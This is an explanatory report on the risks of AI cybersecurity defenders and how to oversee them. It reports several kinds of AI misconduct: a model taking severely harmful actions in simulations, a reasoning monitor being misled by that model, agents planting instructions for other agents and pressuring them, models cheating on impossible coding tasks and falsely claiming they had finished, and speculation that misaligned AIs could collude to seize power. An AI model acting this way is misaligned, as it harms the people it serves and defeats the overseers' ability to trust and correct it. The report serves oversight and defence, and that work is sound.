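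This matters for AI defenders because developers often train new models on material written by older ones. If a company's first patching model had a harmful tendency, the next one could inherit it from repair notes that contained nothing suspicious. Besides inspecting the notes, the company would need to know which model wrote them and whether the two models were related.

These experiments show what tampering could do but don't measure how often it happens. The known case closest to an insider attack involves access to a defensive model, with no change to its training. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), unauthorized users reached Mythos through an outside contractor while US agencies were using the model. EM360Tech reports that Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating the claim. Such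 users could learn which flaws the model finds and which it misses, but could not change what it does for other customers.

### Manipulation through what a defender reads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or a piece of code, which is called prompt injection. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The team found two ordinary security flaws that seemed useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team then combined these flaws with a hijacking of the agent, and that the combined attack worked about half the time. It let them control the computers the agent could access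 in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

OpenAI presents this as a successful collaboration to find and fix flaws. ChatGPT Agent is not a defender, but an AI patcher would combine the same two weaknesses, ordinary software bugs and a model that reads text from strangers. It would also have access to far more valuable systems.

Code can mislead an AI reviewer even without hidden instructions. Ghanem cites tests by Ullah and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged whether programs were vulnerable. Trivial renaming changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much better at finding flaws, so these rates are probably out of date. Filters also remain vulnerable. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that works even against the best-defended systems.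 It generates universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a system's protections for many different requests.

AI agents also try to manipulate one another. During AISI's July exercise, an agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and obey them. Another left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. On the message board at OpenAI, a single agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents working for it pressed others to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group. In both cases, a message from one misaligned agent could redirect others without a human attacker.

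The clearest example of an AI defender misled by what it read is an Anthropic monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. When Anthropic tested it on the earlier incidents, it missed the attack by Mythos 5. The monitor judged that no real harm was occurring because the model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 had not been trying to fool the monitor. OpenAI found that Astra models could also evade such monitors when researchers told them to, although it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text.

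Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, did catch these behaviors reliably. The filters on a publicly released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. So a customer could protect itself from one misled monitor by adding a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model's description of its own actions.

### Are the models getting better?

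Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran it with newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem without knowing its original cause.

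Anthropic has since rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", which doesn't mean that the model never misbehaves. Anthropic knows far more about its models than outsiders do, but it is judging its own product, and its tests have missed serious problems before. Its pre-release audits gave no warning that Mythos 5 was capable of misalignment this severe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points to a similar problem with the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave that model a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behavior appeared only afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

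There is also some evidence that AI could help correct these faults. In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, AI systems working as automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. If such methods work widely, correcting a model's bad tendency could become routine. However, somebody has to notice a failure before making it a target, and AISI calls finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". A company would also need to be sure that its automated researchers didn't have the fault they were supposed to remove.

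### Has a deployed defender harmed its users?

None of these incidents involved a deployed AI defender damaging the systems it was protecting. Outside tests, AISI saw no clear indication of anything like its July incident. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, many from its own tests and training, and found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack.

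The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that no widely used AI defender has caused a disaster on the scale of CrowdStrike's, because one would be hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence against quiet failures, such as a patcher that leaves certain flaws unfixed. AI defenders have also had few chances to do harm on their own, because people still approve the repairs that products such as Claude Security suggest.

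## Does it help to use several different AI defenders?

Suppose three AI defenders check the same traffic and each misses 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three. But if a tenth of each defender's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a kind of attack that none of their training data covered, about one attack in a thousand gets through. That is still ten times better than a single defender, but a thousand times worse than if the misses were independent.

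### The mathematics of failing together

Safety engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor. If *n* defenders each miss a share *p* of attacks, and a share *β* of those misses has a common cause, the share that they all miss is about

*βp* + [(1 − *β*) × *p*]ⁿ

The term *βp* covers attacks that defeat every defender for the same reason. The other term covers attacks that every defender misses, each for a different reason. With three defenders, a *p* of 1% and a *β* of 10%, the two terms are 0.1% and 0.00007%. With two defenders, the total is already down to 0.108%, so the third adds little and a fourth would add almost nothing. Halving *β* would nearly halve the total. A customer with two defenders therefore gains more by making them less alike than by buying a third.

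Real causes don't divide so neatly into shared and separate ones. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee, who studied software reliability, showed that programs can fail together simply because some inputs are hard for all of them. Ghanem applies their model to AI systems that check each other's work. For two defenders it gives

E[*a*(*X*) × *b*(*X*)] = E[*a*(*X*)] × E[*b*(*X*)] + Cov(*a*(*X*), *b*(*X*))

Here *X* is an attack drawn at random from those the defenders face, *a*(*X*) is the chance that one defender misses it, and *b*(*X*) is the chance that the other does. E means the average over all attacks. The left side is the share of attacks that both miss, and the product on the right is what that share would be if the defenders failed independently. Cov, the covariance, is positive if attacks that are hard for one defender tend to be hard for the other, and negative if each is strong where the other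 is weak.

For example, suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and each of two defenders misses 0.1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each defender misses 9.1% of those. Each then misses 1% of attacks overall. If their failures were independent, 0.01% of attacks would get past both. Instead, 0.083% do, and the difference of 0.073 percentage points is the covariance. The defenders fail together because the same attacks are hard for both, even if they share no code or supplier.

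Littlewood and Miller later showed that the covariance can also be negative, which helps the customer. Suppose half of all attacks come by email and half through web pages. One defender misses 1.9% of the email attacks and 0.1% of the web attacks, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 1% of attacks overall, but both miss the same attack only 0.0019% of the time, about a fifth of the rate expected if their misses were independent.

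These averages assume that attacks arrive at random, but a real attacker can choose which ones to send. If the attacker in the earlier example learned which attacks were hard to stop and sent only those, the share that got past both defenders would rise from 0.083% to 0.83%.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure how independent a system that checks code is from the system that wrote it. Testers divide the rate at which the checker misses the writer's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3. If the two systems were independent, the ratio would be 1. Like the tests for withheld work, this method covers only flaws that people already know about.

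### When another defender adds risk

Defenders with privileged access can do damage as well as prevent it. Suppose a hospital hires three patching services, and any one of them can install an update on its own. If an attacker has a 1% chance of subverting each service in a given year, the chance of subverting at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Using three services instead of one makes the hospital less likely to miss a flaw but about three times as likely to receive a malicious update.

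Voting greatly reduces this risk. If the hospital's machines accept an update only when at least two of the three services approve it, the attacker has to subvert two of them. If each service has a 1% chance of being subverted, independently of the others, the chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

The drawback is that good repairs may be delayed. The table compares the possible rules, assuming that each service is also offline 5% of the time and that these failures are independent too.

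| Who must approve an update | Chance of a malicious update in a year | Share of time when no repair can go out |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's only service | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Two out of three is a good compromise here, since it does better than a single service on both counts. But even when all the services are online, a repair must wait for a second service to check it, which could matter if attackers are already using the flaw. The figures also depend on the services failing independently. If a tenth of subversions had a common cause, such as a stolen password that worked at all three companies, the risk under the two-out-of-three rule would be about 0.12%, four times as high.

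Something also has to count the votes. If one program does this for the whole country, whoever controls it doesn't need to subvert any of the services. Having each machine check for two signatures made with separate keys is safer, although the checking program could still have a bug.

Monitors that can only raise an alarm need a different rule. It usually makes sense to investigate if any one of them reports an attack, because an unnecessary alarm does less harm than a malicious update. But three monitors that each flag 1% of harmless events could together flag nearly 3%, and busy staff might start to ignore the alarms.

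### Do programs by different authors fail differently?

Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to use variety to make systems more reliable. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all used the same specification and did not communicate. After every program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran each one on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of the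 shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 trial cases. On the million random cases, 27 of those 48 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

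One geometric mistake caused most of the problems. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will cover them. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages. Among pairs of faulty programs by different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 65% of pairs by the same agent.

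The researchers then took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages make voting look somewhat better than it is, because the worst program accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting can suppress one bad program because the other two outvote it, but if two of the three share a mistake, they outvote the one that is right. The worst groups failed on 419 cases, about as many as a typical faulty program alone. The experiment also covers only one small program, which each combination of agent, model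 and language wrote once.

A broader test gave less encouraging results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 tests of extreme cases, such as the largest input allowed. About 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain on the ordinary tests, and 72% did on the extreme cases. This is a problem for defense because attackers look for unusual inputs.

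The team measured reliability as the chance of passing every test for a problem. Voting raised it from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent programs would have, and groups of five 44%, so adding programs barely brought the result closer to independence. The next table breaks down the figure for groups of three by what their programs had in common.

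| Feature | Same for all three programs | Not the same for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 27% | 44% |

Varying the prompts made hardly any difference, even though one of them asked for unconventional solutions. A company that runs three copies of one model with different instructions therefore gets much less protection than it might expect from three defenders. The choice of models to combine also matters. Mixing GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash captured 59% of the possible gain in groups of three. With five votes, one pair of weaker models did worse together than the two did alone, on average.

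No mixture beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS reached 0.98 by itself. A hospital that only wanted fewer mistakes might do better to find and use the best model. Voting makes more sense if the hospital can't tell which model is best, or if it worries that someone has subverted the best one.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, about how values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were. Counting shared failures may therefore make programs look more different than they are.

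Contest problems are short and clearly specified, unlike hospital software, and the study didn't include the largest models. Ghanem points out that neither this study nor the missile experiment with AI agents has been peer reviewed yet. But both found that AI-written programs fail together, and that some variety is better than none.

### Are better models becoming more alike?

If models make more similar mistakes as they improve, variety will become harder to find just as people come to rely on AI more. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for such a trend in 130 language models. They compared the models' answers on two large multiple-choice tests. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers had to correct for accuracy. The simplest form of the correction is

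*k* = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

where *c*obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and *c*exp is the share that independent models of the same accuracy would give. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so *c*exp is 82%. If they actually match on 91%, then *k* is 0.5. A value of 0 means independence and 1 means that they always fail on the same questions. The measure that Goel's team used also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes account of how confident each model was.

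Researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

Models may also grade similar models too leniently. In another experiment, nine models graded answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. An AI that reviews patches could make the same error if it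 resembled the AI that wrote them.

Later evidence on the trend is mixed. On Nogueira's contest problems, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, which seems to contradict Goel, but the two studies made different comparisons. Goel compared models of similar ability, whereas Nogueira's least correlated pair combined a strong model, GPT-OSS, with a middling one, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best models may be becoming more like one another and less like other models. In that case, a customer could get some variety by pairing the best model with a weaker one, but would lose some accuracy.

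### Rules that don't learn

Another way to vary the defenders is to include one that isn't a language model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on gates, which are filters that check what an AI agent is about to do and can block it. One gate was a list of 174 fixed text patterns. Four others were language models, GPT-5.5 and three from Anthropic. Yang ran them on 1,119 example actions, such as changing a database or publishing a password. A gate should block 560 of these.

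The list of rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the models missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two models that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation gives 1.1%, but 5.2% got past both.

Yang expresses this as the number of independent gates that a combination is worth:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

*P* is the share of dangerous actions that every gate in the combination misses, *g* is the geometric mean of the gates' individual miss rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the two models, *P* is 0.052 and *g* is 0.105, so *n* is 1.3, which means the second model added about a third of what an independent one would have. For the rules and one model, *n* is about 2.1.

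If passing an action to a human for review counts as a miss, any two of the models were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent gates, while the rules and any one model were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. All four models were equivalent to only 1.65 and let 19 dangerous actions through, compared with between 7 and 14 for the rules and a single model. If passing an action to a human counts as a catch, the advantage of combining the rules with a model is less clear, because the four models let five actions through and the rules with one model let through between two and ten.

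Using a model from another vendor made little difference. Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the other models, and the pairs were equivalent to about 1.3 gates, much the same as two Anthropic models. This fits an older result that Ghanem cites, in which nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs and made broadly the same errors. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable.

Improving one defender doesn't always improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud services to its list, which cut the list's miss rate on its own by a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three models had missed, because the models already caught those actions. A company that chose its defenders by their individual scores would have paid for the new rules without catching anything more.

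The rules also missed 53% of a set of actions that they had not been written for. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade them, and an attacker who had read the list could word a command so that no pattern matched. Yang also ran the gates on dangerous code collected by another team. The rules and the models failed together more often on this code than in the main test, about halfway between independence and the greatest overlap possible. Yang therefore claims only to have found no clear correlation in the main test, not to have shown that the gates are independent.

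Measurements like these may also not apply to the model a service actually supplies. For 50 of 112 batches of questions in the experiment, the service supplied an older Anthropic model than Yang had requested, usually with no warning in the conversation. A hospital could choose two defenders that fail differently and later find that one of them had changed.

### Would different alignment methods fail together?

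Three patching services might use different models and still become misaligned in the same circumstances, because their developers used similar methods to align them. Ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail, to find out which of these extremes the techniques were closer to.

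Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. In a variant, another AI rates the answers using principles that people wrote. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from the judgments of a weaker supervisor.

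Dung and Mai conclude that these three share almost all their failure conditions. Each could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, if good behavior in training didn't carry over to new situations, or if judging a task weren't easier than doing it. One difference is that collusion between AIs can't corrupt ratings that come only from people.

None of the three reliably prevents emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general. Researchers discovered this by training models to write insecure code. That is a little worrying when developing patchers, which may be trained on a lot of flawed code, although they learn to repair it rather than write it.

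Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but the debaters could collude. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. Collusion doesn't affect this technique, but a model that became deceptive early enough might trick the researchers. Dung and Mai therefore think the two techniques would complement each other well, if developers can combine them. Both could still fail if a model drew dangerous lessons from its training.

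Another proposal, Scientist AI, would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. It avoids most of the seven conditions, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. Competition pushes every supplier toward the cheap techniques, so a customer may find that competing services all use them.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned from published research and did not measure how often techniques fail together. Two techniques might share a weakness that rarely matters, or one that almost guarantees joint failure, so the analysis can't supply a value for *β*. It is still a good reason not to assume that two vendors' models will be misaligned independently. The British tests in which models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked outsiders are another reason.

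### Which differences matter most?

Ghanem lists six things two AI systems may share: their training data, the earlier models they derive from, their training procedure, the tools around them, their method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching to another vendor changes only the training procedure and perhaps some of the earlier models.

Varying the method of checking seems to matter most for avoiding shared blind spots. Yang's rules, proof checkers and human reviewers all add variety, as does fuzzing, which doesn't rely on a language model to identify what is suspicious. Each method has its own gaps. Fuzzing, for example, can detect a crash but not a quiet data leak. Among language models, using a different model helps somewhat, using a different programming language helps less, and using a different prompt hardly helps.

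Using different AI defenders doesn't help if they all follow the same bad instructions, so someone has to check the instructions too. Some of the AI-written missile programs failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles. If a hospital's specification mistakenly lets any employee download every patient's records, three services could all approve a program that allows this because it meets the specification.

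The best kind of difference also depends on what the customer is worried about.

| Possible failure | What helps most | What helps little |
|---|---|---|
| An outage or a withdrawn license | Separate suppliers and cloud providers | Two products built on one supplier's model |
| A stolen signing key | Separate keys, staff and update systems | Several models behind one update system |
| A blind spot | A different method of checking | A second language model, even from another vendor |
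| Misalignment | Different training methods, or safeguards that don't learn | Another vendor that trains its models the same way |
| Bad instructions | A separate check of the instructions | More defenders that follow them |

The row on misalignment is the least certain because it rests mainly on Dung and Mai's reasoning, whereas experiments support the row on blind spots. A customer can get much of the benefit of variety without giving several defenders privileged access. One service could install repairs, while the others could only read the code and object.

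### Defenders that cooperate

Error statistics rest on the assumption that failures are accidental, so they can miss deliberate collusion. Two defenders could miss completely different planted flaws in every test and still agree to let one particular attack through. The low correlation between their errors would not reveal this agreement, because they would have no reason to act on it during a test.

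In the LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden wrote that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils". In that case, several defenders would offer little more protection than one.

A commenter, GideonF, replied that one of the AIs might do better by siding with humans. People could offer one of three AIs that were able to take over and share everything equally 80% of all the resources civilization might ever reach, in return for help against the other two. If the takeover was certain to succeed and the AI cared only about its expected share, it should accept whenever its chance of winning and getting the 80% was above about 42%, since 42% of 80% is roughly the third it would get from the takeover. The other AIs could make it a better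 offer.

Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they couldn't enforce it or check that the AI meant to keep it, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Finnveden agreed that his own claim was "not a slam dunk" but doubted that humanity would credibly offer such a large share.

The disagreement is largely about who can make believable promises. Ruthenis may be right that people would struggle to verify an AI's promise, but AIs planning a takeover would also have to trust each other to share the gains. They might be able to establish that trust better than people could, for example by inspecting each other's code. If they couldn't, each would have to worry that the strongest would turn on the rest after the takeover.

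Several AIs seem more useful if at least one of them is aligned. Kokotajlo said he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but one of them would still need an aligned AI. He thought this unlikely because the extra work of aligning an AI would probably put a company more than three months behind. Tom Davidson was more hopeful about a world where only one company solves alignment, and he considered this a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project.

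Correlation also affects the chance of getting at least one aligned AI. If five companies each had a 20% chance of producing one, and their outcomes were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. If they all used the same methods and succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 20%.

The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that AI agents cooperate in harmful ways. But those agents were copies of two models from one company, working on similar tasks, so the attack provides little evidence about whether rival companies' defenders would cooperate. Even among these closely related agents, some didn't take part.

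Cooperation between the services would weaken voting, because two disloyal services can approve a malicious update under the two-out-of-three rule. Requiring all three to agree would let one loyal service block the update, but a disloyal one could then block an urgent repair. A hospital could make cooperation harder by keeping the services from communicating with each other. It could also send one service a fake proposal to cooperate that appeared to come from another, and see whether the service reported it. A capable service might recognize the proposal as a test and report it for that reason alone.

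## Who oversees the defenders?

If a hospital sends one of its services a fake proposal to cooperate, somebody has to interpret the reply. The imagined patching service needs an overseer who can tell a good repair from a bad one and keep up with perhaps 2,000 repairs a day. People can do this as long as they understand the work at least as well as the service does. Once they don't, the obvious overseer is another AI, which needs an overseer too. However long this chain gets, somebody still has to trust the system at the end of it.

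The chain can end with an overseer whose task is easier than the defender's. Factoring the product of two large primes can take years, but anyone with a computer can check the answer in a moment. Checking a patch is partly like this. If a known attack crashes a program before the patch but fails afterwards, the patch stops that attack. Showing that the patch hasn't opened a new hole is much harder, because the overseer has to search for unknown flaws, which is the defender's own job.

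An overseer can also be useful without being especially clever if its failures are independent of the defender's. Sometimes it can stop a system without understanding it, just as a fuse melts when the current is too high, whatever is wrong with the appliance. But this is only a good solution if people can manage for a while without the system.

### People who watch a reliable machine

People and language models learn about software in different ways, so they should make different mistakes. Ghanem cites research showing that images altered to fool image-recognition models affect people only when they have very little time to look, and even then much less than they affect the models. But he doesn't assume that a human reviewer is independent of the AI, because a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first may adopt its assumptions.

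People also check a machine less as it gets better. Ghanem relies on a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that people supervising a usually reliable system come to trust it too much and stop checking it properly. This affected experts as well as novices, and training did little to prevent it. People stayed more alert when the system's reliability varied.

A reviewer who spends two hours on each repair can check about 1,000 a year. If one repair in 1,000 is bad, the reviewer will see about one bad repair a year, after approving hundreds of good ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in the 1980s. As automation becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, so they are out of practice when a difficult case arrives.

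Neil Perry and colleagues (2023), whom Ghanem also cites, found a similar problem among programmers. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was far weaker than current models, so the experiment is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code today. The participants were also writing code themselves, whereas the patching service's reviewers would be judging finished repairs. Still, the results suggest that working with an AI can increase people's confidence without improving their judgment.

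Some of these problems can be fixed. Ghanem suggests asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which another group of researchers found reduces over-reliance. He also suggests having them practice without the AI and hiding known faults among the real work. If one repair in 50 had a planted fault, each reviewer would see one about every two and a half weeks, and the hospital could measure how many they caught. Reviewers who never overrule an AI that is known to make mistakes are not reviewing its work, even if the official procedure says they are.

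### AI systems that vouch for AI systems

An AI overseer could read all 2,000 repairs without getting bored. Some companies already use AI to check AI. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), a summary of discussions with financial firms, mentions specialized agents that compare their findings before any engineer sees them, which reduces wasted work.

It is much harder for an AI to judge whether another AI is safe to trust. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at UK AISI argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that relying on AIs for this could go badly wrong even if every AI involved is honest. They consider a plan in which people first establish that one model isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. That model then helps produce the evidence that its successor isn't scheming, and so on for each new model, while people gradually hand over more of the work.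 A country would be following a similar plan if it asked its trusted patching service to vet the service's replacement.

Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model isn't scheming. Some of the work behind it is easy to check, such as writing the code for an experiment. Other tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly. For example, researchers may have to infer from a model's answers on an honesty test how it would behave in a situation where it could cause a disaster, because nobody can safely test that directly.

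If developers train an AI researcher to produce work that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some may be mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Eventually the AI's arguments may be too complicated for people to follow.

Today's models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors now, but they may miss more of them with later models and tasks that are harder to check.

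An assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it is sound but people mistakenly treat the studies as independent. Suppose people start with even odds that a new defender is safe, and ten studies each double the odds in its favor. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance that the defender is unsafe. But if all ten rely on the same theory about how models behave, they might be worth little more than one study. The odds would then be about 2 to 1, leaving about a one in three chance that the defender is unsafe. This mistake is more likely when AI systems do the research, because they share training data and can produce more studies than anybody can compare.

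Scientists usually correct such errors eventually. Physicists believed for decades that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory contradicted the idea. But an error about a powerful AI might not be discovered until the AI is released.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train the AI on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope that it also learns to do the harder ones well. But they couldn't confirm this without being able to judge the harder tasks. Alternatively, they could split a hard question into easier ones, for example by having two AIs debate it until a human judge needs to settle only one point. But some of the easier questions would still be matters of judgment, and existing methods have no good way of combining uncertain answers that might all be wrong for the same reason.

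This is an argument, and it comes with no experimental evidence of how often such errors would occur. The team proposes an experiment in which some AIs hide errors in a collection of research papers and people try to find them with help from other AIs.

The argument also applies more to some kinds of oversight than to others. It is easy to test whether a repair stops a known attack, so an AI may oversee individual repairs well. Deciding whether the service deserves the signing key requires predicting how it will behave in circumstances that nobody has tested. A country could sensibly use AI to check repairs for years before letting it make that decision.

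### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside institutions can provide a different kind of independence, because they need not share a company's interest in selling its model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wants the evaluators to be able to check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

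In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation requires. Apollo will study whether selected models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

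This is less than employees can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the program and praises the choice of partners, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

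Conversations matter because records don't contain everything. In the Hugging Face case, an assessor might have found the early alert in a log, but would probably have had to ask somebody why the test continued.

Employees may be reluctant to answer. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes Balesni's account. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up.

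Outsiders have learned useful things with less than full access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue operations but could not make them very robust. It expected this to change within months. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo benefits from such access, but METR's forecast partly supports its concern.

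Better access won't make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about how a model behaves outside test settings. NPR also describes an unequal relationship, since evaluators depend on the cooperation of the companies they judge. The tasks that OpenAI has announced are to examine and report, and none includes the authority to stop a model.

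### Accords, laws and regulators

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, calls for four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board that makes sure problems get fixed. It specifically calls on companies to ensure that their models don't hack systems in unintended ways. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Its six signatories develop AI models or make the chips for them, and another company that built a patching service on one of those models would have made no commitment under it.

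The Decoder describes Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills, and reports that Anthropic supported all three. California legislators have also proposed a public register of AI auditors, which could help customers find out who had checked a defensive AI system but wouldn't by itself give auditors anything to inspect.

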